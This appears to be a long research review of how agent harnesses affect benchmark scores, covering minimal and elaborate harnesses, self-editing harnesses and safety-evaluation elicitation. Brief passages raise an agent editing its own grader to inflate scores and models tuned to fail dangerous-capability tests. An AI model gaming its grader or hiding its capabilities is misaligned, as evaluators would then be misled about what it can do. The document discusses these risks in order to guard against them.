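Malena's advantage over fresh attempts came mostly from choosing better what to submit. If someone had picked each run's best submission using the hidden test scores, fresh attempts would have averaged the 71.0th percentile and Malena the 71.2nd. An agent has to choose using scores from its own validation data, which lowered the average by 6.8 points for fresh attempts and 1.9 for Malena. Malena could keep using the same validation data, but Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that each fresh attempt set aside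 different data, so the harness was comparing scores from different tests.

The records of Malena's runs help explain why it didn't need a search rule. In the whale competition, it soon settled on a program that measures how similar two tails look and finds the closest known whale. It kept that design for the rest of the run while trying better image models, higher resolutions and new thresholds. It could also reuse its data-loading code and partly trained models, which an agent that starts afresh would have to rebuild.

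Adding more agents didn't help. On 14 of the harder competitions, one agent won medals in 55.7% of its runs (48.2% to 62.9%). Encouraging it to delegate work to helpers gave 45.2% (38.1% to 54.8%), and running three agents side by side gave 52.4% (42.8% to 61.9%). When the three could also send each other messages, the rate fell to 33.3% (23.8% to 40.5%), a significant drop. The three agents shared one machine, so they competed for its graphics processor. Splitting fixed hardware among agents was a poor idea here, but three agents with a machine each might do better.

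The researchers also took tools away from Malena. Removing the tools for running jobs in the background made no significant difference. Removing those and the tool that reports the remaining time and hardware use lowered the medal rate by 8.9 points (1.7 to 15.9). The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of the time and hardware tool, which is plausible, but they never removed that tool alone. The model might have been able to keep track of a 24-hour run with either the background job tools or the time and hardware tool.

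The medal rate was 10.6 points lower (3.7 to 17.9) when the model was sent four short, automatic reminders of the time during the run. The researchers think the unexpected messages may have distracted it. The effect seems implausibly large for four reminders, and with this many comparisons, one or two significant results could be due to chance.

### The simple agent against four elaborate ones

Removing parts from one's own harness may show only that those parts were badly built. Brilliantov and colleagues therefore compared Malena with four harnesses that other teams had built for machine-learning tasks. MLEvolve grows a tree of programs and combines the best branches. AiScientist gives one coordinating agent separate operations for analysis, coding and experiments. Arbor's coordinator keeps a tree of ideas and sends them to other agents to test, and ScienceFlow runs several workers in parallel.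 Within each row of the table, all the agents had the same model, machine and 24-hour limit, on 30 competitions.

| Model | Malena's medal rate | Lead over Arbor | Lead over AiScientist | Lead over MLEvolve | Lead over ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 0.0 (−5.6 to 5.6) | 7.8 (0.0 to 15.6) | 10.0 (3.3 to 16.7) | not run |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 16.7 (10.0 to 22.5) | 15.4 (8.7 to 21.9) | 23.3 (17.5 to 28.4) | 38.1 (31.1 to 45.0) |
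| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | −5.6 (−13.3 to 2.2) | −1.1 (−10.0 to 7.8) | 17.8 (8.9 to 26.7) | 10.0 (1.1 to 17.8) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | not run | −2.2 (−7.8 to 3.3) | −4.4 (−10.0 to 1.1) | not run |

With the three stronger models, no elaborate harness won significantly more medals than Malena, but this doesn't show that they performed equally well. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor was 5.6 points ahead of Malena, and the interval for its true lead extends to 13.3 points.

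Gemma 4 31B seems to have done better with MLEvolve than with Malena. Its medal rate was 4.4 points higher, which could be luck, but its average percentile was also significantly higher, at 42.9 compared with 32.4 (a gap of 10.5 points, 6.4 to 14.7). MLEvolve prompts the model for one program at a time and tracks the search itself, so a weak model doesn't have to manage a day of work.

Malena did best with GLM 5.2. The researchers had run most of their earlier experiments on that model, using nearly the same competitions, so some of this lead may come from tuning. But they kept the background-job tools even though Malena had scored slightly higher without them, so they weren't choosing the design on score alone.

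They also put work into the rival harnesses, fixing two faults that stopped MLEvolve and ScienceFlow from working with GLM 5.2. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, they found that MLEvolve spent so long on each reply that it had little time left to search. Lowering the reasoning effort from maximum to medium raised MLEvolve's medal rate on ten competitions from 0% to 25%, so they used medium.

When Malena and AiScientist were given equal time with GLM 5.2, model use cost about $12 per run for Malena and about $2 for AiScientist, because Malena's single session kept resending its whole history. Renting the graphics processor for a day added between $24 and $85, so the total costs were proportionally closer.

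MLE-bench's competitions are public, so a model may have seen winning solutions in training. The researchers compared Malena's code with 1,350 human solutions and found no suspicious overlap. This is good evidence against copying, but it doesn't rule out that a model remembered which approach had won, so they also used NatureBench, where agents try to beat results from recent scientific papers. With GLM 5.2, Malena succeeded on 21.7% of 40 tasks (15.0% to 27.5%) and AiScientist on 17.5% (12.5% to 22.5%). With Kimi K3 they were almost equal, at 26.7% and 27.1%. MLEvolve trailed with both models, but it checked its score only about half as often as the others, and agents could check as often as they liked and keep their best score.

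### Who makes the critical decisions

On MLE-bench, an agent that trains a good program but fails to submit valid predictions gets the worst possible percentile. So leaving more to the model also creates more ways to fail that have little to do with machine learning. In September, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels that make this easier to examine.

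They tested the levels on ComtradeBench, where an agent downloads trade records through requests that sometimes fail. The data include duplicates and rows of totals that the agent should leave out. The critical decisions are how to handle these problems and when to submit.

| Level | The harness | The model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Fetches every page, retries failures, cleans the records and submits them | Fills in a template | Seven models submitted identical records |
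| L1 | Fetches the pages and writes the final file | Decides whether to retry or skip after a failure | No model skipped in 120 runs |
| L2 | Provides the basic tools | Makes every decision and submits the records | Average scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 |

L0 hides differences between models because the harness makes every decision on which they could differ. On the benchmark's original leaderboard, a Kimi model and a Claude model both scored 97.5, and a script with no model scored 96.8. A buyer might have concluded that the two models were equally capable, even though their scores came almost entirely from the harness.

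The original grader made this worse by checking the format of a submission and the agent's own report of its work, but not the records themselves. It gave invented records the same score as correct ones, 0.987. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a grader that compares the submission with the true records and penalizes both missing and wrong ones. With the new grader, all seven models still tied at L0, but with perfect scores. The scores fully separated the models only when the researchers changed both the grader and the harness.

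At L2, the model has to copy the cleaned records into its final submission. Llama 3.3 70B had fetched about 83% of the records at L1, where the harness wrote the file, but submitted nothing usable at L2 and scored zero. At least part of its problem was producing the submission, so the zero doesn't show that Llama can't cope with an unreliable service. The researchers dropped one task because it required copying 750 rows, more than fits in one submission, so even a model that made every decision correctly would have scored at most 0.46 on it.

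L1 was supposed to separate judgment from clerical work, but it left only one decision to the model, and every model always chose to retry. A better compromise might be to let the model save its records in a file and submit the file. The model would still have to decide which records belong there, but wouldn't have to retype them.

Some failures at L2 did involve judgment. On the task with duplicates, GPT-4o either did very well or scored zero. In 30 runs, it often began by asking for page 0, which was off by one. It tried a different page number in 14 runs, all of which succeeded, and the other 16 failed. At L0, the harness would have fetched the right pages, so the model's failure to recover from its own mistake would not have appeared.

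These results come from five tasks of one kind, and two were too easy to separate the best models. The underlying rule applies more widely, though. In any test meant to measure how well a model recovers from errors, the harness must leave the recovery to the model, because otherwise the score describes the whole system, including the harness.

### Does the need for human design shrink?

The results with Gemma suggest that human design matters less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores that can be used to check this on software tasks. The ranges below show how much scores varied between harnesses. For SWE-bench Verified, the ranges exclude the makers' private harnesses.

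| Benchmark | Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 76.4% | 18.4 points |
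| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 80.2% | 20.8 points |

On SWE-bench Verified, the spread in scores between harnesses was much narrower for the Opus models than for GPT-4o. Some narrowing is inevitable as scores approach 100%, but that doesn't explain all of it, because the odds of solving a task, p / (1 − p), also differed less between harnesses. GPT-4o's odds were 2.1 times as high in the best harness as in the worst, compared with only 1.3 times for the Opus models. With Opus 4.5, the hundred-line mini-swe-agent scored 76.8% and the much larger OpenHands scored 77.6%.

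Different teams ran these tests with different settings, so the scores don't come from a controlled experiment, and the Opus row combines two models. Harnesses also improved between 2024 and 2026, and the lowest scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from an early version of SWE-agent. Newer models may show a smaller spread partly because people had stopped using bad harnesses by the time they were tested.

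Scores still varied by harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Among 20 models with results in at least three harnesses, the median spread was 13.6 points, and the strong models in the table had larger spreads. The lowest scores for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came from their makers' own products, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. A command-line task can involve installing software, waiting for programs and deciding when to stop, so the harness can hinder the model at more points than in a small code repair.

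Another way to test the value of human design is to follow one harness as its developers add to it. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, with the same Qwen model. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice.

The average score was 30.5%, with no significant trend across releases (rank correlation 0.208, p = 0.231). But token use grew from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. Later releases had longer instructions and took more turns, and each turn resent the whole conversation.

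Individual releases scored between 23% and 39%, with some of the best results among the earliest. Much of that range could be luck. A release's two runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which implies a standard error of

√(0.123 / 2 / 100) = 0.025, or 2.5 points

If all 35 releases were equally good, the highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about four times that, or ten points. The actual range was 16 points, so some releases were probably better than others, but we can't confidently say which.

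Ben Sghaier and colleagues show that months of development improved this model's performance on these tasks very little. Because they used the same model throughout, they can't show whether stronger models need less help. The developers may have been adding features for newer models or for jobs that the benchmark doesn't include. The researchers also stopped every run after ten minutes, so a release that helped the model work longer would probably not have scored higher for it.

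Starace's GAIA experiment suggests the opposite, since the strongest Anthropic model gained the most on the harder questions, although differences in tools may explain much of that. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) also reports that earlier work on a web-design guide and a harness for long coding jobs had raised Claude's performance well above its baseline.

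These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate human-written strategy from access to information or tools. The EPFL and Apple researchers found that search rules were of little use to strong models, but Malena did worse without the tools for checking the time and running background jobs. A better model may know how to search a page or plan an experiment, but it can't know how many hours remain unless the harness gives it a way to check.

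### Freehand

*Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published on December 1, describes a harness that follows this idea almost literally. It provides little more than a command shell, a memory that the model manages and a meter for keeping track of resource use, and leaves all other decisions to the model. The prompt has about 200 words and prescribes no workflow. The model sets its own time limits on commands and edits its own context, so it decides what to remember. Most harnesses instead shorten the history automatically once it reaches a fixed length.

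With frontier models, Freehand outscored the model makers' own harnesses (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) in all 11 settings tested. It scored 5.1 points higher on average and cost 49% less. In a side-by-side rerun, the other harnesses took 17% to 62% longer than Freehand. Freehand also beat a harness that offered only a shell but imposed a fixed workflow and fixed time limits. The team therefore argues that leaving those decisions to the model helps even when the tools are already minimal.

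With less capable models, the makers' harnesses again scored higher. This is better evidence than the old leaderboard scores that the ranking of harnesses changes with model strength, because one team compared the harnesses on both strong and weak models. But Zeng and colleagues also designed Freehand, and presumably chose its prompt after seeing how models behaved. A test by another team on unfamiliar tasks would be more convincing.

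A plausible explanation for the reversal is that a fixed time limit helps a model that fails to set one, as Kimi K3 did in PI, but may only hinder a model that sets its own.

Weak models can gain a lot from human or automated design. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a specialized harness raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on the USPTO benchmark from 33% in mini-swe-agent to 58%, and raised the smaller Qwen3.6-35B's from 16% to 48%. A company that uses a small model to save money therefore has much more reason to pay for harness engineering than a company using a frontier model. Testing the small model only in a minimal harness would seriously underestimate what the company could get from it.

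### A minimal harness is still somebody's design

Even a "minimal" harness like Malena can contain a lot of human judgment. Its designers chose which commands the model could run, wrote a program to stop jobs before they used up the memory, and decided what to tell the model when it paused. When they shortened the prompt by removing their general advice and examples, the average percentile of a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro rose by 4.1 points (1.7 to 6.5). That test used single six-hour attempts, but it shows that even advice that looks harmless can change a score.

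The main objection to minimal harnesses is that the same short design may suit some models better than others. *SWE-EVO* (2025), a benchmark of larger software changes, found that two GLM models, unlike the others tested, did much better in SWE-agent than in OpenHands. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-swe-agent and 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex, according to Guo and colleagues. An evaluator who used only mini-swe-agent would have accurately reported 33.9% as the result with the least human help, but that figure would be a poor estimate of how well GPT-5 could use a command line.

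Training can cause such differences. Li and colleagues cite Polar, a method for training models inside existing harnesses. The same model's gains from training with Polar ranged from 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its own harness, to 22.6 points in Codex. The gain was probably much larger in Codex because the model was already used to Qwen Code. A low score in an unfamiliar harness can therefore reflect a lack of practice with its commands and message format, which a developer can fix without making the model better at programming.

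The main reason to use a minimal harness is that it contains less human knowledge of the tasks. An evaluator has to choose some design, and a short one is also easier to publish, inspect and apply to every model. But giving every model the same harness doesn't make the harness neutral. ARC Prize's Standard harness, for example, is the same for every model but gives an advantage to those that write good notes.

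Evaluators can measure how much even minimal harness design affects scores by testing a model in two or three harnesses that contain no strategy but differ in how the model issues commands and what information it retains. If the model scores 40% in one and 60% in another, neither score can be treated as its unaided performance.

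## Letting the model write its own harness

Even the shortest harness reflects somebody's decisions, such as how long a command may run and how much of its output the model sees. An evaluator can leave those decisions to the model. If the model designs its own prompts, tools and workflow, human design contributes less to its score. A model that does badly in an unfamiliar harness can also change the harness.

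### One round of editing

Most of these systems repeat a cycle that *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* divides into diagnosing failures, proposing edits, validating them and deploying the result. Self-Harness, the June 2026 system by Zhang and colleagues, is a clear example.

The model first attempts a set of practice tasks in its current harness. In one of them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to write a program called extract.js. It created the file, ran into errors while editing it, and eventually deleted it. The grader failed the run because the file was missing.

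The system then groups failed runs together only if they match on what the grader rejected, how the agent's behavior contributed, and the general habit behind that behavior. A timeout during a long download and a timeout after fifty repeats of the same command go into different groups, since they need different repairs.

The same model reads a description of these groups and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. One of Qwen's edits added a warning after tool errors to create any missing file immediately. With the edited harness, Qwen recreated extract.js, tested the output and left the file in place.

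The system tests each proposal on the practice tasks and on a second set, the check tasks, whose transcripts the model never reads. If Δp and Δc are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, it accepts an edit only when

Δp ≥ 0, Δc ≥ 0 and max(Δp, Δc) > 0

The system therefore rejects an edit that gains five passes on the practice tasks but loses one on the check tasks. It merges the accepted edits into the harness and starts the next round.

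### Nine gains out of nine

Zhang and colleagues ran Self-Harness with three models on three benchmarks. In AppWorld, the only benchmark not already described, agents carry out tasks across several simulated apps.

| Benchmark | Model | Practice tasks | Check tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
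| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5% → 58.2% | 34.8% → 40.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.1% → 42.5% | 18.2% → 39.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-5 | 53.7% → 58.2% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7% → 62.8% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0% → 60.0% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| AppWorld | GLM-5 | 47.8% → 92.2% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

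Every score rose, but this is less impressive than it looks because the acceptance rule discards any edit that lowers either score. Zhang and colleagues call the check tasks "held-out", and the model never saw the transcripts from those tasks. However, the scores on them were used to select edits, and the published results appear to come from the same runs used for that selection.

An edit with no real effect has slightly better than even odds of not lowering the score on each set, so it will pass the rule a little more than a quarter of the time. If the model proposes four such edits in a round, the harness will probably adopt at least one.

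The sets were also small. The SWE-bench Verified set had 33 check tasks with two attempts each, so GLM-5's rise from 48.5% to 50.0% is one extra pass in 66 attempts. But luck can't explain the largest gains, such as GLM-5's rise of nearly 37 points on 90 check tasks in AppWorld. Some of that rise may come from knowledge of the test, since the accepted AppWorld edits concerned how to signal that a job is complete, as well as how to retrieve all the relevant data.

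The accepted edits that Zhang and colleagues print for Terminal-Bench are mostly sensible advice for any command-line work, and none of them reveals an answer. For example, MiniMax's harness included instructions to produce a first version of the required file early, and to stop and reconsider after 50 tool messages.

### Editing the harness it is running in

In Self-Harness, people choose in advance which parts of the harness the model may edit. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Qiankai Xu, September 2026) describes a system that removes most of those limits. The model starts with 49 lines of code, containing a prompt of a few sentences, a command shell and a loop that runs the model's commands. It solves a batch of tasks, then opens a new session in the same harness, reads the complete records of its work and rewrites the code. The next session, including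 the next round of editing, runs on the new version.

Each of the five rounds used 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks. Xu scored the result on held-out tasks that the system never ran during editing.

| Model | 49-line harness | Self-written harness | Maker's or usual product | Gain from editing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% | 5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
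| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% | 1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

After five rounds, three of the four models roughly matched the professionally built harnesses, which were Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for the GLM models. Sol did so in three independent runs, with averages ranging from 60.2% to 61.0%.

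Nearly all of Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out. The original 49-line harness passed every command's full output to the model, so the output of one careless search could exceed the model's input limit and end the run. This happened on 65 tasks in BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark that Sol had not practiced on. With its own harness, which shortened long outputs, Sol answered 57 of those 65 tasks correctly, and its score on the benchmark rose from 34% to 90%.

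That one repair accounts for most of the gain on unfamiliar benchmarks. Sol gained an average of 12.5 points across five of them, but only 1.6 points when BrowseComp-Plus is excluded, with an interval that includes zero. If the starting harness had already shortened long outputs, as most do, the average gain would have been much smaller. The gain from self-editing therefore depends heavily on which faults people leave in the starting harness.

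The process can go wrong, as it did with GPT-5.6 Luna. In the first round, Luna added code that deleted old messages when the history grew long. In customer-service tasks, those messages included the customer's request, so the agent kept searching for something to do until time ran out. Luna treated these long runs as pointless repetition and cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. Xu's system accepted each version because the code ran, without checking whether the score had fallen.

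Even Sol made this kind of mistake. In a later stage of practice on different tasks, it added a rule that made it impossible to complete one category of tasks on the assistant benchmark GAIA2, and its score there fell from 47% to 38%.

### Rewriting the harness during a game

Both of these systems learn from finished tasks. In *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model instead revised its harness during a single long game, without restarting the game. Joel Zhang, one of the lead authors, had repaired Gemini's harness by hand during the Pokémon streams.

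The agent starts with a screenshot, a text map of the visible area, the game's buttons and a generic prompt. At regular intervals, the "Refiner", a separate call to the same model, reads the recent moves and looks for problems such as walking in circles or making no progress toward a goal. It then rewrites the prompt and adds, changes or deletes specialist helpers, saved programs and memories. The agent continues from the same place in the game with the new harness.

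On Pokémon Red and Emerald, Karten and colleagues compared this system with the same minimal starting harness left unedited, and with a hand-built harness that had a pathfinder, a damage calculator and a list of objectives. They counted the button presses needed to reach each milestone. Continual Harness closed more than half the gap between the minimal harness and the hand-built one. Most of the remaining gap was in gyms with a lot of dialogue and in battles that needed planning over several turns.

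The benefit of self-editing depended on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached all of Emerald's 31 milestones at a median cost of $130 when it could edit its harness, compared with 98% of them for $215 in the minimal harness. Gemini Flash-Lite reached 20% of the milestones in the minimal harness, but only 3% to 13% when it could edit its harness. Testing a weak model with a harness it wrote itself can therefore understate its ability.

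In a later post, also titled *Continual Harness*, Karten (2026) reported results on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.54% for $774 with this system, compared with 8.25% for $5,674 in Hermes, another harness that lets a model save memories and programs.

Part of the cost difference comes from the stopping rules. Continual Harness ended a game once the agent used five times the human action count on a level, while Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 actions. The different limits hardly affect the scores, because levels finished that slowly earn almost no credit.

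A better explanation for the scores is that the model in Continual Harness reused saved programs, which produced 62% of its actions. The model in Hermes wrote similar programs but kept throwing them away, and used only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls to save anything. Both harnesses allowed the model to build a library, but only Continual Harness got it to do so. That difference came from how people designed the harnesses. The experiment also didn't include a run of Gemini in a plain harness, so it doesn't show how much the self-editing added.

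### What people still supply

Each of these systems needs five things from people, and some of them can carry knowledge of the test.

| Human input | Example | Knowledge of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | Self-Harness begins with a prompt that names Terminal-Bench; Continual Harness begins with a text map of the screen | Some, if people wrote it for one benchmark |
| Practice tasks and grader | Xu's system supplies 300 graded tasks from the five benchmarks it is later scored on | A great deal |
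| Acceptance rule | Self-Harness consults scores on the check tasks; Xu's system checks only that the code runs | A great deal in the first case, almost none in the second |
| Parts open to editing | Self-Harness lists the settings a model may change | Usually little |
| Budget | Continual Harness stops at five times the human action count on ARC-AGI-3 | Some, since the limit uses the benchmark's human baseline |

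The practice tasks and grader matter most, because the evaluator chooses them and so decides what the model can learn. If a benchmark's grader accepts only an unusual answer format, the model can work out the format from its failures and write it into the harness. No engineer has told it the format, but it now has information that a model in a plain harness would lack.

People can also steer the process through its design, even when the model writes the edits. After trial runs in which the harness collected rules that fitted only single tasks, Xu limited new code to 500 lines in the first round, falling to 100 in the last. For ARC-AGI-3, Karten made three changes to Continual Harness, including running the Refiner whenever the agent lost a game or finished a level. In both cases, people who had seen earlier failures tuned the process.

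The instructions for editing the harness matter too. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark of learning over a long series of puzzles, found that simple expert advice greatly increased how much agents stored in their harnesses. Most of its runs used small models, so stronger models may need less advice. Some designs also stop the model from editing part of the harness. In *Prime Agent* (2026), which builds Continual Harness into a working agent, the model can add notes, programs and helpers and return to earlier versions, but it can't rewrite the basic prompt.

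An agent that writes its own harness should never be able to change its grader. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends storing grading scripts and logs where the agent can't change them, because otherwise editing the grader may be the easiest way to raise a score.

### The same money spent on more attempts

Self-editing uses many runs, and an agent can raise its score simply by trying a task several times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, therefore gave each method five rounds of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These are the average scores of three models:

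| Method | Without test results | With test results, best of five |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | not applicable |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each learning from the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Rewriting one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Rewriting the harness separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In the first column, the model had to pick or revise its answer without knowing whether it was right. In the second, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed its tests. Rewriting the harness for all tasks did worse than five ordinary attempts in both columns. Wang and colleagues found that the best rewritten harness averaged 69.7% success on a single attempt, only two points above the original.

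A supporter of self-editing could object that a developer pays for a good harness once and can then use it on thousands of tasks, while five attempts at one task don't help with later ones. That would justify a high initial cost, but only if the harness helps on new tasks.

### Trying the harness on new tasks

To check this, Wang and colleagues let the models edit their harnesses using 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, chose the best version on another 10, and scored it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after editing. With so few test tasks, the experiment could have missed a real gain of a few points, but a gain as large as those in Self-Harness is unlikely.

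Xu's results on held-out tasks from the same benchmark were much better. Sol rose from 66.7% to an average of 84.7%, and GLM-5.3 from 50.6% to 63.2%. Both models were newer than those Wang and colleagues used to edit harnesses, and they started from a harness with no time limits on commands and no protection against long outputs. Fixing such faults helps on almost any command-line task, but helpful edits are harder to find once they are fixed.

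ARC-AGI-3 is a sharper test because each game has different rules. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, asked models to use OpenCode, a general coding harness, to write an entire harness from a nearly empty folder. The models then played five games, read the records and revised their harness twice. Lehmann and Vahdati scored all three versions on 20 other games, and repeated the process 27 times across nine combinations of model and reasoning effort.

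After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the five practice games but only 2.80 on the other 20, with an interval from −1.44 to 7.35. The difference,

8.42 − 2.80 = 5.62 points,

is how much the practice games overstated the improvement. Its interval, 1.78 to 9.77, excludes zero.

The models were also bad at deciding when to stop revising. They could leave their harness unchanged, but all 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines. If they had kept whichever of the three versions did best on the practice games, the average gain on the other games would have been 4.53 points (0.81 to 8.68), and the number of harnesses that ended up worse would have fallen from 12 to 5. This rule would also have protected a model like Luna from its own harmful edits, but Lehmann and Vahdati thought of it after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

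Self-editing works much better on ARC-AGI-3 if the model can keep editing while it plays. Wang and colleagues started with a version of the VISTA harness without its evolving memory and let the model write new memories, programs and instructions during each game. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5%, compared with 43.3% for the same number of actions in the fixed harness. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1% to 38.2%. One tool the models wrote compared successive screens to show what a move had changed.

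These edits didn't have to help with any other game. They were more like a person's notes on a puzzle than an improved product, and taking useful notes is part of learning an unfamiliar game. The gains are therefore good evidence that the models could adapt. However, people had built the visual harness the models started from, and the scores were each run's best.

### Lending the harness to another model

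Swapping self-written harnesses between models can show why a harness helps. If it helps only the model that wrote it, it probably compensates for that model's habits. A harness that helps every model contains either a general improvement or knowledge of the test. The swap also shows whether writing a good harness requires a capable model.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, had seven models edit harnesses and measured how much the edits helped three of them. They scored each task before using its record for an edit, so an edit could not raise the score of a task it was based on. On any one benchmark, the best and worst editors differed by at most 3.1 points. On SkillsBench, a test of following saved procedures, edits by Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model in the study, added 3.8 points, while edits by Claude Opus 4.6 added 2.3.

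Opus failed one task because it forgot to filter a stream of data for events marked "finish". It passed with instructions written by either Qwen or Opus, and the two sets of instructions listed nearly the same steps. But 3.1 points isn't negligible when the gains are small. On a tool-use benchmark, one editor's changes added only 0.6 points.

The model that used the harness mattered more. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained up to 19.3 points from 20.7%, while Opus gained 2.6 from 74.2%. The much weaker Qwen3-32B gained only 4.4 points from 3.6%, even though it had the most room to improve. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened a saved procedure in 25% of its runs and followed it in 14% of those. Opus opened one in 96% of its runs and followed it in 76% of those. Something similar may explain why Flash-Lite got worse in Pokémon.

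The quality of the model writing the harness seems to matter much more when it has to write the whole thing. Lehmann and Vahdati gave GPT-5.6 Sol harnesses that Claude Sonnet had written, and Sol scored close to zero with them but far better with its own. The weaker GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, still did poorly with Sol's harnesses. In the study by Lin and colleagues, editors only added instructions, procedures and memories to a harness that already worked, which is easier than writing the program that plays the game.

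### How unaided is a self-written harness?

The first harness in Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment comes closest to the literal meaning of "unaided". The model wrote it before receiving a score on any game. The model had documentation, a coding tool and up to ten chances to repair a harness that wouldn't run, but no human strategy. These first versions averaged 24.5% on the 20 games. Later versions measure what the model can do after graded practice on five similar games.

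A high score in a self-written harness is strong evidence of the model's own ability, provided the scored tasks were held out and the starting harness contained no solution to them. GPT-6 Astra scored between 92.6% and 97.6% in harnesses it had built, so it evidently didn't need a person to work out how to play these games. Designing a harness also had little room to improve its score, since it scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's private games with only its maker's memory features.

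A low score is much weaker evidence. Claude Opus 5 averaged 40.0% on the 20 games in harnesses it had written and revised. With Tycho, a harness that Lehmann and Vahdati had earlier helped develop by hand, it scored 100% on all 20. Tycho's developers had used all the public games to choose its strategy, so some of the 60-point difference comes from tuning to the test. Even so, Opus 5 could clearly play the games far better than its own harnesses allowed, so its low score reflected its ability to design a harness as well as its ability to play.

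## Why safety evaluators add effort on purpose

If the ARC-AGI-3 games had tested a dangerous skill, an evaluator who saw only Claude Opus 5's score of 40% in its own harnesses might have concluded that the model was fairly safe. But anyone with a better harness could have made the model perform far better.

Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, are meant to find out what a determined user could get a model to do. That user would write prompts, build tools and fix whatever went wrong, so evaluators have to do the same work when they elicit a model's capabilities. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would have produced. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves half of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model solves 35% in a plain harness, but would solve 60%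 after two weeks of engineering. If nobody does the engineering, the company releases the model without the safeguards.

A developer selling an agent wants a high leaderboard score, but a company testing its own model for danger may prefer a low score on that test.

### METR's 2024 guidelines

METR's 2024 guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities gave several reasons not to test the model exactly as it stands. Someone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one can train it further. Even if nobody can alter the model, many users will try different prompts and tools. A developer might also have tuned the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while leaving the underlying skill intact.

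Evaluators following the guidelines first train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and put it in the best harness they have. They then improve the set-up on a *development set* of tasks and take the score from a separate *test set*. Held-out tasks like these help catch an inflated score, but overfitting can also hide some of what the model can do in a safety test, because a harness fitted too closely to the development tasks may do worse on the test tasks.

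METR divides the remaining failures into spurious failures, real limitations and tradeoffs. For example, if an agent has to recover a password from a practice server and its run ends without an answer, the category depends on why the agent didn't give one.

An agent may find a weakness in a server, ask for permission to exploit it, and stop to wait for a reply from a user who doesn't exist. This failure is spurious because it has nothing to do with hacking skill, and one sentence in the prompt would prevent it on every task. Evaluators should remove all such failures, even those that first appear in the test set. They can repair the set-up and rerun the task, get the agent past the obstacle and let it continue, or count the run as a success.

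Alternatively, the agent may have misunderstood how the server encrypts passwords and tried attacks that could never work. METR would call this a real limitation because it has no obvious fix. The evaluators should try to correct it on the development set with more training or better tools, but if it happens again on the test set, the failure counts. Telling the agent which attack to use would let it succeed, but METR considers a failure spurious only when the missing facts would help on every task, such as today's date or how the tools work, and not when they concern one particular task.

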